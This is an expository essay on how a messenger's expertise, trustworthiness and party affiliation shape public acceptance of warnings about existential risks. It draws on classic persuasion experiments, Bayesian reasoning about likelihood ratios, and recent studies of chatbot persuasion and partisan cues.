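# Messenger credibility and partisan identity in warnings of existential risk

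## Why listeners judge a warning by who gives it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Possible examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Very few people can check for themselves how dangerous these are, so most listeners decide how much to believe a warning partly by who they think the messenger is, whether a person or an organization. Psychologists have studied the influence of messengers since at least the 1930s, and political scientists later studied how much the messenger's party matters.

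Three newspapers could print the same warning, "An engineered virus could end human civilisation for good within fifty years," and attribute it respectively to a virologist, a Democratic senator and a Republican senator. A Republican reader may assume that the virologist knows the subject, suspect the Democrat of wanting new regulation, and give the Republican a fair hearing. A Democratic reader may judge the two senators the other way round. Neither senator knows more virology than the other, so if a reader trusts one more, the reason can only be what the reader believes about their motives and loyalties. Knowledge may also explain a difference in trust between the virologist and either senator.

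### Why existential risks make listeners depend on messengers

People have some experience to guide them when they face ordinary hazards. The philosopher Bostrom (2002) pointed out in *Existential Risks* that human attitudes to danger developed through repeated encounters with wild animals, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics, and that societies learned to manage these hazards by trial and error. An existential catastrophe allows no second trial, and most of the serious candidates have no precedent.

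With existential risks, listeners can't use past predictions to find out who is reliable, as they usually would. A weather forecaster builds a reputation from hundreds of forecasts that come true or fail. Someone who wrongly assures the public that a technology is safe may be proved wrong only by the catastrophe itself, when it is too late for anyone to use the lesson. Someone who warns of a one-in-ten danger will see nothing happen nine times out of ten, even if the estimate was exactly right. Without a track record, listeners judge messengers by their credentials, apparent motives and affiliations.

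The legal scholar Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that the public tends to worry more than experts do about vivid, familiar risks but less than experts do about rare catastrophes. If he is right, people who warn of such catastrophes usually start with an audience less concerned than they are.

Listeners also judge a warning by its source because the evidence is technical and often thin. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom writes that estimates of a 10 to 20 per cent total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, but relied heavily on subjective judgment. He also observes that when an analysis finds the chance of a disaster to be extremely low, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much greater. Before the first atomic test, for instance, some people worried that the explosion might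 ignite the atmosphere. This is now known to be physically impossible, but an outsider in 1945 could only have asked whether the physicists were competent and candid. Even a reader who can follow such a calculation has to judge the people who made it.

Politicians end up giving warnings of existential risk because the remedies require government action. Protection from these risks is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, and Bostrom notes that markets may undersupply such goods. Legislators have to propose and defend treaties, bans and research budgets, and when they do, the public hears the warning from people with party labels.

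Giving people better information may not make them rely less on trust when they judge a risk. *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000), an influential study of 91 participants, concluded that trust in the authorities managing a hazard affects perceived risk only when people lack knowledge of their own. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards and could not reproduce the result. People who trusted the regulating authorities more saw less risk, whatever their level of knowledge, and the link was slightly stronger among those who felt well informed.

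Both studies are correlational, and both concern trust in the managers of a hazard, who mostly reassure, rather than in those who warn about it. Still, the larger study gives little reason to expect informed listeners to stop caring who is speaking. It also covered asteroid impacts, a hazard close to the subject here. Participants had encountered it less than any other hazard on the list, and their ratings of its riskiness varied most.

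### Source credibility and the Yale experiment

Researchers call a messenger's believability source credibility and usually divide it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the audience's belief that the messenger can know the truth, and trustworthiness is the belief that the messenger will say what he or she knows, without a hidden motive. An audience may see one without the other, for example by considering a tobacco company's chemist expert but untrustworthy, or a worried neighbour honest but ignorant. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, therefore examines which form of trust people rely on as well as whether trust matters.

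Two Yale psychologists, Hovland and Weiss, reported the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They wrote articles for and against a proposition on each of four disputed topics, then attributed identical texts to different authors or periodicals. For example, students read the same article arguing that a practical atomic submarine was possible, attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 93.7 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3 per cent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

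The senior researcher appeared as a guest lecturer in the students' history course and presented the reading as a survey about newspapers and magazines, so that they would not connect that questionnaire with the experiment. The students gave their opinions again right after the reading and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three times, and each read four articles, which gave 244 cases. The table shows the share who moved towards the article's position minus the share who moved away from it.

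| Topic | More credible messenger | Net change | Less credible messenger | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines without prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* | 22.9% | A right-wing newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
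| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned the articles' content about equally well whoever signed them. On a four-question quiz, they averaged 3.36 correct answers after reading the credible messengers and 3.26 after reading the others, a difference well within chance. But they declined to accept what they had learned from the less credible messengers. The exception was the topic of cinemas, which makes sense because a film-gossip columnist may well seem to know something about them.

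Four weeks later, agreement with the credible messengers had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving the two groups almost level. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people gradually stop connecting an argument with the person who made it. They had chosen messengers who could plausibly have taken either side. They expected agreement with a distrusted messenger not to recover when people associate the messenger so closely with a position that one brings the other to mind, as many Americans associate Al Gore with warnings about climate change.

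The experiment is a limited guide to how people respond to warnings. None of its articles dealt with a catastrophe, and its readers were Yale students who had to read what they were given, whereas the public can choose not to. The experiment also varied expertise and trustworthiness together. Oppenheimer was both a physicist and a trusted American, and *Pravda* was neither, so there is no way to tell how much of the 36-point gap came from each quality.

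### Parties as a reason to believe or doubt

For most Americans, the party label is the quickest clue to a politician's motives. A party cue is information about which party or its politicians support or oppose a claim or policy. It can be as small as the letter D or R after a senator's name. A listener's in-party is the party they identify with, and the out-party is its rival.

Party cues can work without hostility. A voter who shares a party's general aims may reasonably rely on its judgment on a subject she has no time to study. Affective polarization, by contrast, is a dislike of the rival party's supporters as people. It is distinct from disagreement over policy, because two voters may want the same tax rate and still distrust each other. Where the dislike is strong, a warning from a rival party's politician can arouse suspicion even on a subject the parties have never disagreed about.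 People may also judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's, a habit researchers call identity-protective cognition.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), political scientists at Leiden University, tested whether a charge of partisan bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans hold a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception that each held. Some first read a short message indicating that the chatbot was biased against their party. ChatGPT still persuaded these people, but 28 per cent less than it persuaded those who had read a neutral message.

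### Belief, support, action and backlash

A warning can convince listeners of a risk without winning their support for a policy or moving them to act. One listener may believe that engineered viruses could end civilisation and still oppose a bill to license laboratories, because she thinks it useless or too costly. Another may support the bill for reasons unconnected with extinction. A third may believe the warning and favour the bill, but never write to a legislator, give money or change a vote. Surveys usually measure belief or policy support because each takes only one question, and action is harder to observe.

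The gap between belief and action may be especially wide for extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI with 1,063 respondents, in which threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test compared message themes, not messengers, and the results do not imply that respondents thought the danger was unreal. They are a reason to ask which of the three outcomes changed whenever a messenger is said to "work".

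A warning can also fail in two ways. In a dismissal, the listener hears the warning but does not raise their estimate of the risk. In a backlash, the listener moves away from the messenger's position and ends up less worried than before. Backlash is much worse, because the messenger would have done better to stay silent, whereas dismissal only wastes some effort. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues make the same distinction in the graphs of their later work on the sleeper effect. When persuasion fades, opinion returns towards where it was before the message, and what they call a boomerang effect begins when opinion moves past that point, further from the message's position.

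*Pravda*'s net change of zero in the Yale experiment is consistent with readers dismissing the source. The columnist's −3.8 per cent on steel is weak evidence of backlash because it amounts to one student out of 26. Hovland and Weiss also acknowledged that they could not tell whether trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less so. They would have needed a neutral baseline, such as the same article with no name on it.

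### How a survey experiment isolates the messenger

Ordinary polls cannot show whether people take their views from their party or choose a party that suits views they already hold. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and of the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of moderation of AI systems. The study interprets this pattern as consistent with party cues, but the pattern fits both explanations.

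A survey experiment can test whether the messenger changes how people respond to a warning. Researchers write one warning, prepare versions that differ only in the messenger's name or party, and randomly assign each respondent one version. Random assignment makes the groups about equal in age, education, party and prior opinion. If people who read a version attributed to a virologist worry more than those who read one attributed to a senator, by more than chance would produce, the attribution caused the difference. A thorough design adds one group that reads the warning with no messenger named and another that reads no warning. Suppose that people who read no warning rate the danger at 40 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that those who read the unattributed warning rate it at 45. An average of 40 among the senator's readers would mean that they dismissed the warning, while an average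 of 36 would mean that it caused a backlash.

Researchers often report such gaps in standard deviations, which lets them compare surveys that used different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. The size of an effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread:

effect = (average with the messenger − average without) ÷ standard deviation

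If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 5 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group would be more worried than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the persuaded person would be the more worried about 56 times in 100. This is conventionally called a small effect. Nobody would notice it in conversation, but it could still matter in a close vote.

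Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes roughly 390 people in each group, so an experiment with three messengers and a comparison group needs about 1,600. An average can also hide opposite effects in the two parties. If a Democratic senator raises concern among Democrats by 0.2 and lowers it among Republicans by 0.2, an audience split evenly between them will show no average effect, so careful studies report results for each party separately.

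Most experiments on partisan messengers come from the United States and deal with climate change or vaccines. Like existential risk, those subjects involve technical evidence and a need for government action, but they also carry years of party conflict that a newer danger may lack, and neither normally involves a claim that everyone will die. Few studies address extinction directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which notes how little is known about how audiences revise their beliefs on the subject, surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The attendees had chosen to come, and no second audience heard the same case from a different speaker.

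## How expertise and trust change what a warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger only if the messenger would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. A smoke alarm that sounds only during fires is worth obeying. One that also sounds when somebody makes toast is worth less, and one that sounds all day is worth nothing, even though it never misses a fire. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to calculate how much a warning should change a listener's belief. The calculation uses the listener's estimates of how likely the messenger would be to give the warning if the danger were real and how likely if it were not.

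### Putting the messenger into Bayes' theorem

The calculation is easiest with odds. A listener who gives a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real holds odds of 1 to 9, because she thinks it nine times more likely to be unreal. On hearing a warning, she multiplies these prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the risk is real than if it is not. The result is her posterior odds, meaning her odds after the warning:

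posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the warning if the risk is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not

Both chances in the ratio are the listener's own beliefs about the messenger, so two listeners may hold different ones about the same person.

Suppose a virologist she considers competent and neutral warns her about an engineered virus. She believes he would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so her odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9. As a probability, that is 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or about 31 per cent.

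Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 alleged dangers, of which 100 are real, the virologist would warn of 80 real ones and 180 unreal ones, so 80 of the 260 warnings, or 31 per cent, would be correct. A listener can therefore respect the virologist's competence and still reasonably think that this warning is probably mistaken.

The table repeats the calculation for other messengers, each time with a starting belief of 10 per cent. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows the listener's final belief if the messenger could have warned but stayed silent.

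| How the listener sees the messenger | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| A politician who would warn either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Someone for whom warning is costly | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% | 7% |
| Someone likelier to warn when the risk is unreal | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% | 25% |

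The politician's warning does not change the listener's belief about the danger, because she expects him to give the same speech whether or not the danger exists. She can expect this without thinking him a liar or a fool, for instance because his party already wants the laboratory regulations that the warning would justify. Dismissing a warning can therefore be a sensible response to what she believes about the messenger, though she may be wrong about him.

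A messenger with something to lose, such as a virologist whose own laboratory would have to close, speaks up about only 40 per cent of real dangers but almost never raises a false alarm. This warning moves the listener furthest, to 47 per cent. False alarms matter so much because the ratio divides by them. If the neutral expert caught every real danger instead of four in five, his ratio would rise only from 4 to 5, but halving his false alarms would raise it to 8. This is a problem for anyone who warns of existential risks, because listeners have almost no way to count their false alarms.

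A warning can cause a backlash only if the listener thinks it is more likely to come if the danger is unreal than if it is real. She might suspect an activist of inventing dangers to embarrass one industry while keeping quiet about real ones that another industry causes. But then the activist's silence should alarm her and raise her estimate to 25 per cent. Probably few people think that way about anybody. If listeners follow Bayes' theorem, those who distrust a messenger should usually dismiss the warning, and backlash should be rare.

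The effect of a warning also depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who gives the danger one chance in 1,000 and fully accepts the virologist's credentials would raise her estimate to about four in 1,000. Although her estimate would have quadrupled, in conversation she would sound much like someone who had ignored him.

Several messengers can persuade a listener whom one cannot, provided that they judge independently. Two independent virologists who each have a likelihood ratio of 4 have a joint ratio of 16, which raises the listener's estimate of the risk from 10 to 64 per cent. If the second virologist only repeats the first, the second warning adds nothing. A listener who believes that scientists copy one another, or punish colleagues who dissent, will therefore give little weight to agreement among thousands of them.

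### Why knowledge and common interests both matter

A likelihood ratio of 1 can come from ignorance or from bias. An honest neighbour who knows no virology would be about as likely to warn of a false danger as of a real one, and so would a well-informed lobbyist whose employer pays him to warn people. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguished expertise from bias. They defined a source's expertise as the correlation that people perceive between its reports and what investigation later confirms, and its bias as whatever people expect to push those reports above or below the truth.

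A listener who knows that a campaigner always doubles the death toll can halve the figure and still learn something, but she can't correct for a campaigner who would give the same figure whatever the evidence showed.

*The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, derives conditions for persuasion from a model with a voter and a speaker, which Lupia summarised in lecture slides in 2004. The voter must choose between two options. The speaker tells her "better" or "worse" and can lie, and she is unsure what he knows and what he wants. If nothing else constrains him, he can persuade her only if she believes that he is knowledgeable and that they have common interests. A well-informed, public-spirited speaker therefore fails if she misjudges him, while a fraud may succeed if he seems to meet both conditions.

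In Lupia's model, outside forces can substitute for a speaker's personal character, which is commonly assumed to be the key to persuasion. The voter may believe a speaker she doesn't trust if someone is likely to check what he says, if he faces a penalty for lying, or if she can see him make an effort he would be unlikely to make for a lie. A court relies on the first two conditions when it hears sworn testimony from a witness with a criminal record.

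These substitutes work less well for existential risk. Nobody can verify most of the warnings in time, and false alarms are hard to penalize when the alleged danger is decades away. Costly effort is still available. Listeners can see that a researcher has given up a well-paid job to warn about the work done there, even if they don't understand the research.

Listeners can also learn by overhearing. Adam Brown's notes on the book give the example of a Democrat who listens to Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, address Republicans. Limbaugh shares his audience's goals and opposes hers, so he has less reason to mislead them than to mislead her. By the same logic, a rival's supporters may learn more from a warning that a politician gives his own side than from one he aims at them.

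### Warnings against the messenger's own interest

Psychologists studied messengers who argue against their own interests long before anyone applied the idea to catastrophic risks. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) attributed arguments about the powers of the courts and prosecutors to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for reducing those powers, as anyone would expect him to do, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for increasing them. He was no more expert or respectable in the second case, but readers could not explain his argument by self-interest.

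In a study by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment after learning about his background or his audience. He persuaded them more when those facts had led them to expect the opposite position. The researchers distinguished a reporting bias, where listeners think a speaker is unwilling to say what he knows, from a knowledge bias, where they think his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. Listeners may suspect a reporting bias when a politician praises conservation to a room of conservationists, and if he has spent his life among conservationists, they can suspect a knowledge bias even when they believe he is sincere.

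Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) reviewed this research and found consistently that people trust speakers more, and think their message more valid, when the speakers take a position their audience did not expect of them. People usually infer that the evidence must have been strong enough to overcome the speaker's personal interest.

When a messenger speaks against his own interest, the chance of a false alarm in the table falls. This effect depends on the listener knowing what he stands to lose and seeing no hidden gain. If she learns that the virologist with the threatened laboratory has also signed a book contract, she may raise that chance well above 0.05 and lose most of her reason to believe him. A politician who breaks with his own party over a danger may gain credibility in the same way, but only among people who know the party's line.

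### How one message can push listeners apart

Two listeners who both start at 10 per cent can finish at 31 per cent and 5 per cent after hearing the same person, if the first takes the messenger for a neutral expert and the second for someone who prefers false alarms. Cook and Lewandowsky used this kind of reasoning in *Rational Irrationality* (2016) to explain why views on climate change diverged. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians in 2013. A randomly chosen part of each sample read a short text with a graphic explaining that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They measured political outlook by how strongly people supported free markets.

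People who had read the text put the level of agreement among scientists at 91 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent for those who had not. In Australia, readers also became more likely to accept that humans cause warming, and the strongest supporters of free markets moved most. In the United States, the text raised acceptance among most readers but lowered it among strong supporters of free markets, who also came to trust climate scientists less. Like the Yale students who learned the content of articles by writers they distrusted, these Americans took in the information without accepting its conclusion.

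To model how the same evidence can move people in opposite directions, Cook and Lewandowsky used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the others. A simple form of Bayes' theorem can't produce this result, because people who agree on the likelihood ratio always move in the same direction. In the network, support for free markets affects both acceptance of human-caused warming and trust in climate scientists. Those two beliefs together determine how much agreement a person expects among scientists. When she learns that scientists do agree, the model works backward to revise both her belief in warming and her trust in them.

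Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted the network to the survey answers. They estimated that a person who rejects human-caused warming and distrusts climate scientists would still expect a scientific consensus with probability 0.84 in the United States and 0.48 in Australia. They take the American figure as a sign that such people expect scientists to collude or fall into groupthink. For the same distrustful American, the probability of a consensus if warming is real was only about 0.04 or less. News of a consensus therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly one-twentieth at most, which makes it strong evidence against warming for that person.

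That second probability is hard to read as anyone's actual opinion. Someone who thinks scientists would conspire to agree on a falsehood has no obvious reason to expect them to disagree about a truth. So the network may reproduce the pattern of answers without describing how anyone thought. The researchers also did not compare the same people's answers before and after reading the text. They used people who had not read it to represent the earlier beliefs of those who had.

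The backlash is uncertain. The effects were small, and the test of whether the two countries diverged in this way gave p-values of 0.042 on one measure of belief about warming and 0.060 on another, one below and one above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cook and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that van der Linden and colleagues (2015) found the reverse in the United States, where conservatives moved further towards the scientific view than liberals did. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that distrust can explain a divergence than to the claim that messages about scientific agreement regularly cause one.

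Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, explain why surveys rarely show what causes people to reject climate science. Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to reach, and identity-protective cognition is one form of it. One reader may reject a climate report because its conclusion is unwelcome, while another may want only to be right but doubt the scientists who wrote it. Both give the same survey answers, and both may cite distrust of scientists as their reason.

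Measuring trust before people see the message only partly separates honest reasoning from motivated reasoning. A reader may have come to distrust climate scientists years ago because she disliked their conclusions, so even if she weighs a new warning honestly, she starts from a distrust that was motivated. A fall in trust after the message does not prove bad faith either. Someone whose kitchen thermometer shows 60 degrees will rightly conclude that it is broken, and a person who is confident that warming is natural may reason the same way about scientists who say it is not. Reasoning is motivated when a listener changes her standard of proof to suit the answer, and to observe that, a researcher must know what standard she would have applied to the opposite finding.

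### What a charge of partisan bias does

Under the Bayesian account, a messenger should persuade people less if they come to believe that it favours the rival party. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe an experiment that tests this prediction with ChatGPT in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. The misconceptions it covered included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the view of most academic economists without inventing evidence.

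Before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each person one of four screens. One was blank, and another cautioned that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third claimed that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the rival party. The last added true facts and a real photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, to a leading politician of that party. People closer to the Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, and people closer to the Democrats saw him with Donald Trump.

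Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among those who had seen the blank screen, by 0.93 points among those who had read that the training data favoured the other party, and by 0.86 points among those who had also seen the photograph. Persuasion was therefore 23 and 28 per cent lower in the latter two groups than in the blank-screen group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the larger reduction runs from 16 to 40 per cent. The share who gave up the mistaken belief altogether was 34.4 per cent with the blank screen and 22.1 per cent with the photograph.

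The general caution about bias made almost no difference. It warned people that the chatbot might be wrong, while the partisan notices told them which side it might be on. One screen of text may therefore undermine Lupia and McCubbins's requirement of common interests more easily than their requirement of knowledge. But the caution was also milder than the partisan notices, and many users will have heard it before.

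DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the transcripts to learn how the notices worked. People who saw the strongest notice wrote more and argued back more, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. If they had simply given the chatbot less weight, they might have written less or dismissed its arguments. The researchers think this pattern comes closest to what theories of motivated reasoning predict, which is that partisan conflict prompts people to defend their side.

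Druckman and McGrath's difficulty applies here too, because a careful person who suspects a salesman of bias also asks more questions. Some other results don't fit well with the idea that people were defending their party identity. The notices did not have a significantly larger effect on strong partisans, or on the people most hostile to the other party, than on everyone else. They also worked when the mistaken belief was one that the person's own party tends to oppose, such as a Republican's support for rent control. Comparisons between such small groups are imprecise, so they do not rule out motivated reasoning, but ordinary distrust remains a plausible explanation.

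The chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect after the harshest notice, which made a small difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The conversation was short and about economic policy, and people may treat an accusation against software differently from one against a scientist or senator.

### Experiments in which labels made little difference

Other experiments suggest that the messenger matters less. Natasha Goel, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues had people discuss a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT for five rounds or five minutes. They told each participant that they were talking to either ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Goel (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that people became less certain of their beliefs under every label, and 29 per cent reversed their position. The expert label increased the change,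 but the ChatGPT label did not. Goel suggests that the strength of the content may matter more than who people think is speaking.

The conversations failed on two Republican-aligned beliefs, about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. The parties have fought over both for years, so success on other topics may not carry over to a warning that has already become partisan.

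Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that the messenger mattered even less. They gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a short text about either the environmental benefits or harms of AI, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, and compared these readers with people who had read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised optimism about AI's effect on the environment by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a journalist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points with a scientist and 30.4 with a journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and chance alone could easily produce one such result among so many.

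The comparison was a weak test of expertise because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Readers who trusted the journalist to quote correctly were relying on the same expert in either version, and neither label suggested a political party. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a home heating experiment by Hafner and colleagues (2019) that more directly varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was. None of the four kinds of messenger did better than another, although the framing of the message had a substantial effect.

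In Cook and Lewandowsky's climate study, some participants saw a quotation from a highly credentialed climate scientist, along with the scientist's photograph. This slightly raised acceptance of human-caused warming, by about the same amount regardless of how strongly participants supported free markets. But the study did not test the same quotation from anyone else, so the effect may have come from the words rather than the scientist's standing.

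Older research suggests when a messenger's label should matter. Chaiken (1980) found that people who felt involved in a topic responded to the number of arguments in a message rather than the communicator's likability, while less involved people relied more on the communicator. Her experiments varied likability rather than expertise, but people can use credibility as the same kind of shortcut. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) reported two experiments in which a highly credible source could help persuasion, hinder it or make no difference, compared with a less credible one. The recipient's initial opinion was an important part of the explanation.

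Bayes' theorem can accommodate these findings if arguments count as evidence separate from the messenger's word. Each then has its own likelihood ratio, and the listener multiplies her odds by both. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that she can follow the arguments about a virus and finds them strong enough for a ratio of 100. From a starting belief of 10 per cent, she reaches 98 per cent if the neutral expert presents them and 92 per cent if the politician does, so the messenger hardly matters. If she can't judge the arguments at all, she reaches 31 per cent with the expert and stays at 10 per cent with the politician. Most people who see a headline about human extinction are less able to judge the arguments than Goel's participants, who could question the messenger for five minutes.

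## How party identity affects what people accept

People who can't judge the arguments about a danger may still know which party's politicians accept them, and that knowledge alone can change their opinion. Political scientists have produced this effect in experiments for decades, but they still disagree about its cause. The cause matters to anyone giving a warning, because clear evidence should weaken the labels' influence if people follow party labels for lack of other information, but it may not if they follow them out of loyalty.

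### Two explanations of the same reaction

Suppose a Republican who wants light regulation hears that her party's senators oppose a bill to license virus laboratories. She can reasonably guess that she would oppose it too if she read it. On this explanation, she uses the party label as a shortcut to the conclusion she would have reached by reading the bill.

Identity-protective cognition, a term that the legal scholar Dan Kahan popularised, is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. A voter's opinion of a laboratory safety bill will almost certainly not decide whether it passes, let alone whether a virus escapes, but it may well affect how her family, friends and colleagues see her. If they regard laboratory safety as a Democratic concern, she could lose some of their respect by accepting a warning about laboratory leaks. She therefore has a motive to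 find fault with the evidence, even if she isn't aware of that motive.

If a voter uses a party label as a shortcut for judging a bill, a clear summary of the bill should weaken the label's influence, because it gives her the information the label stood in for. If she follows the label to protect her place in her party, the label should keep its influence, because supporting a bill the party opposes would still put that place at risk. She may even use the extra detail to build a better case for her side. Her party leader's opposition should also make her less receptive to arguments for the bill, whereas someone using the label as a shortcut would weigh the leader's view and the arguments together.

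Many findings fit both explanations. Hill and Huber (2019), cited in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that people moved closer to their own party's legislators after learning how each party had voted in Congress. They may have learned something about the bills or just sided with their party. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) raises this objection to a book that attributed such results to motivated reasoning. He argues that people may infer what a policy contains from who supports it, and that both theories predict that the same people will respond most. Strong partisans, for example, trust their party's judgment more and also have more to lose by defying it.

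### Cohen's welfare experiments

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found striking evidence for the power of party labels. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), he gave strongly partisan American students what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed welfare plan. One version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, for up to eight years. The other paid $250 a month, with partial insurance, for a year and a half. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

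The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without it. When their own party supported the plan, liberals supported even the harsh version and conservatives supported even the lavish one.

A second experiment tested 54 liberal students. Those who weren't told where the parties stood rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. The harsh plan was rated 5.00 by students told that Democrats supported it, and the generous plan 3.20 by students told that Republicans supported it. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were influenced by the party labels as much as the others were.

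To compare Cohen's results with those of other researchers, the political scientist John Bullock (2011) expressed them as percentages of the full length of the rating scale. His online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* reports that reversing the party cue moved the students' attitudes by 25 to 43 per cent, while changing the plan moved them by 15 to 21 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, the party cue moved the average rating by about 1.5 to 2.6 points and the plan's content moved it by about 0.9 to 1.3.

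The students had paid attention to the details. In a third experiment, 31 conservatives compared the two plans side by side. Those who saw party labels reported reading as closely as those who did not, and remembered about as many details (9.8 on average, against 10.1). In a fourth, 49 liberals read about a job-training programme for people on welfare. If the report mentioned that Democrats opposed it, their average rating fell from 4.97 to 3.67. They also pictured the programme differently, writing more in their notes about harsh features, such as menial work, and less about generous ones, such as good wages.

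Cohen then asked the same 49 students to write an editorial, which they believed would inform real policy. Among students who saw no party label, 76 per cent wrote in favour of the programme, while 71 per cent of those who had read that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. Few experiments on party cues measure anything this close to political action.

The students did not think their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated how much different factors had influenced their opinion, giving the plan's details 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican 3.25. They were much more willing to believe that other people, especially their opponents, followed a party line.

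Cohen's own explanation is that a group defines what a policy means. A Republican who learns that her party supports a job-training scheme will see the scheme as conservative and notice its conservative features. This resembles identity-protective cognition, but Cohen thinks people also use a shortcut, following fellow party members partly because they trust them to share their values. A liberal who read that 95 per cent of Democrats supported a harsh plan might reasonably have suspected that the article had left something out.

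One unexpected result also fits poorly with simple conformity. When Republicans supported the plan, students overall rated the generous version at 4.94 and the harsh one at 3.70. They rated the harsh version somewhat higher than the generous one when Democrats supported the plan, although that difference could be due to chance. So each party was more persuasive when it departed from its usual line, much like a speaker who argues against his own interest.

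The experiments are better evidence about committed partisans than about the public. Bullock counted between 28 and 79 students in each, and Cohen had selected them for their strong views. The parties in his reports were almost unanimous, and most of the reports quoted politicians making their case. When Cohen removed the quotations and gave only the percentages, in a further test with 29 liberals, Democratic opposition still lowered the generous plan's rating from 5.20 to 4.07.

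### Whether rivals repel more than allies attract

A party label could draw a politician's supporters towards a policy or drive the other side away. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson tried to separate these effects during the 2008 presidential campaign, using immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures. Barack Obama and John McCain took the same position on each issue, so he could truthfully attribute the same policy to either man, as he explained in a 2014 article for the *American Journal of Political Science*'s website. Some participants read that Obama supported the policy, others read that McCain did, and a comparison group read no name.

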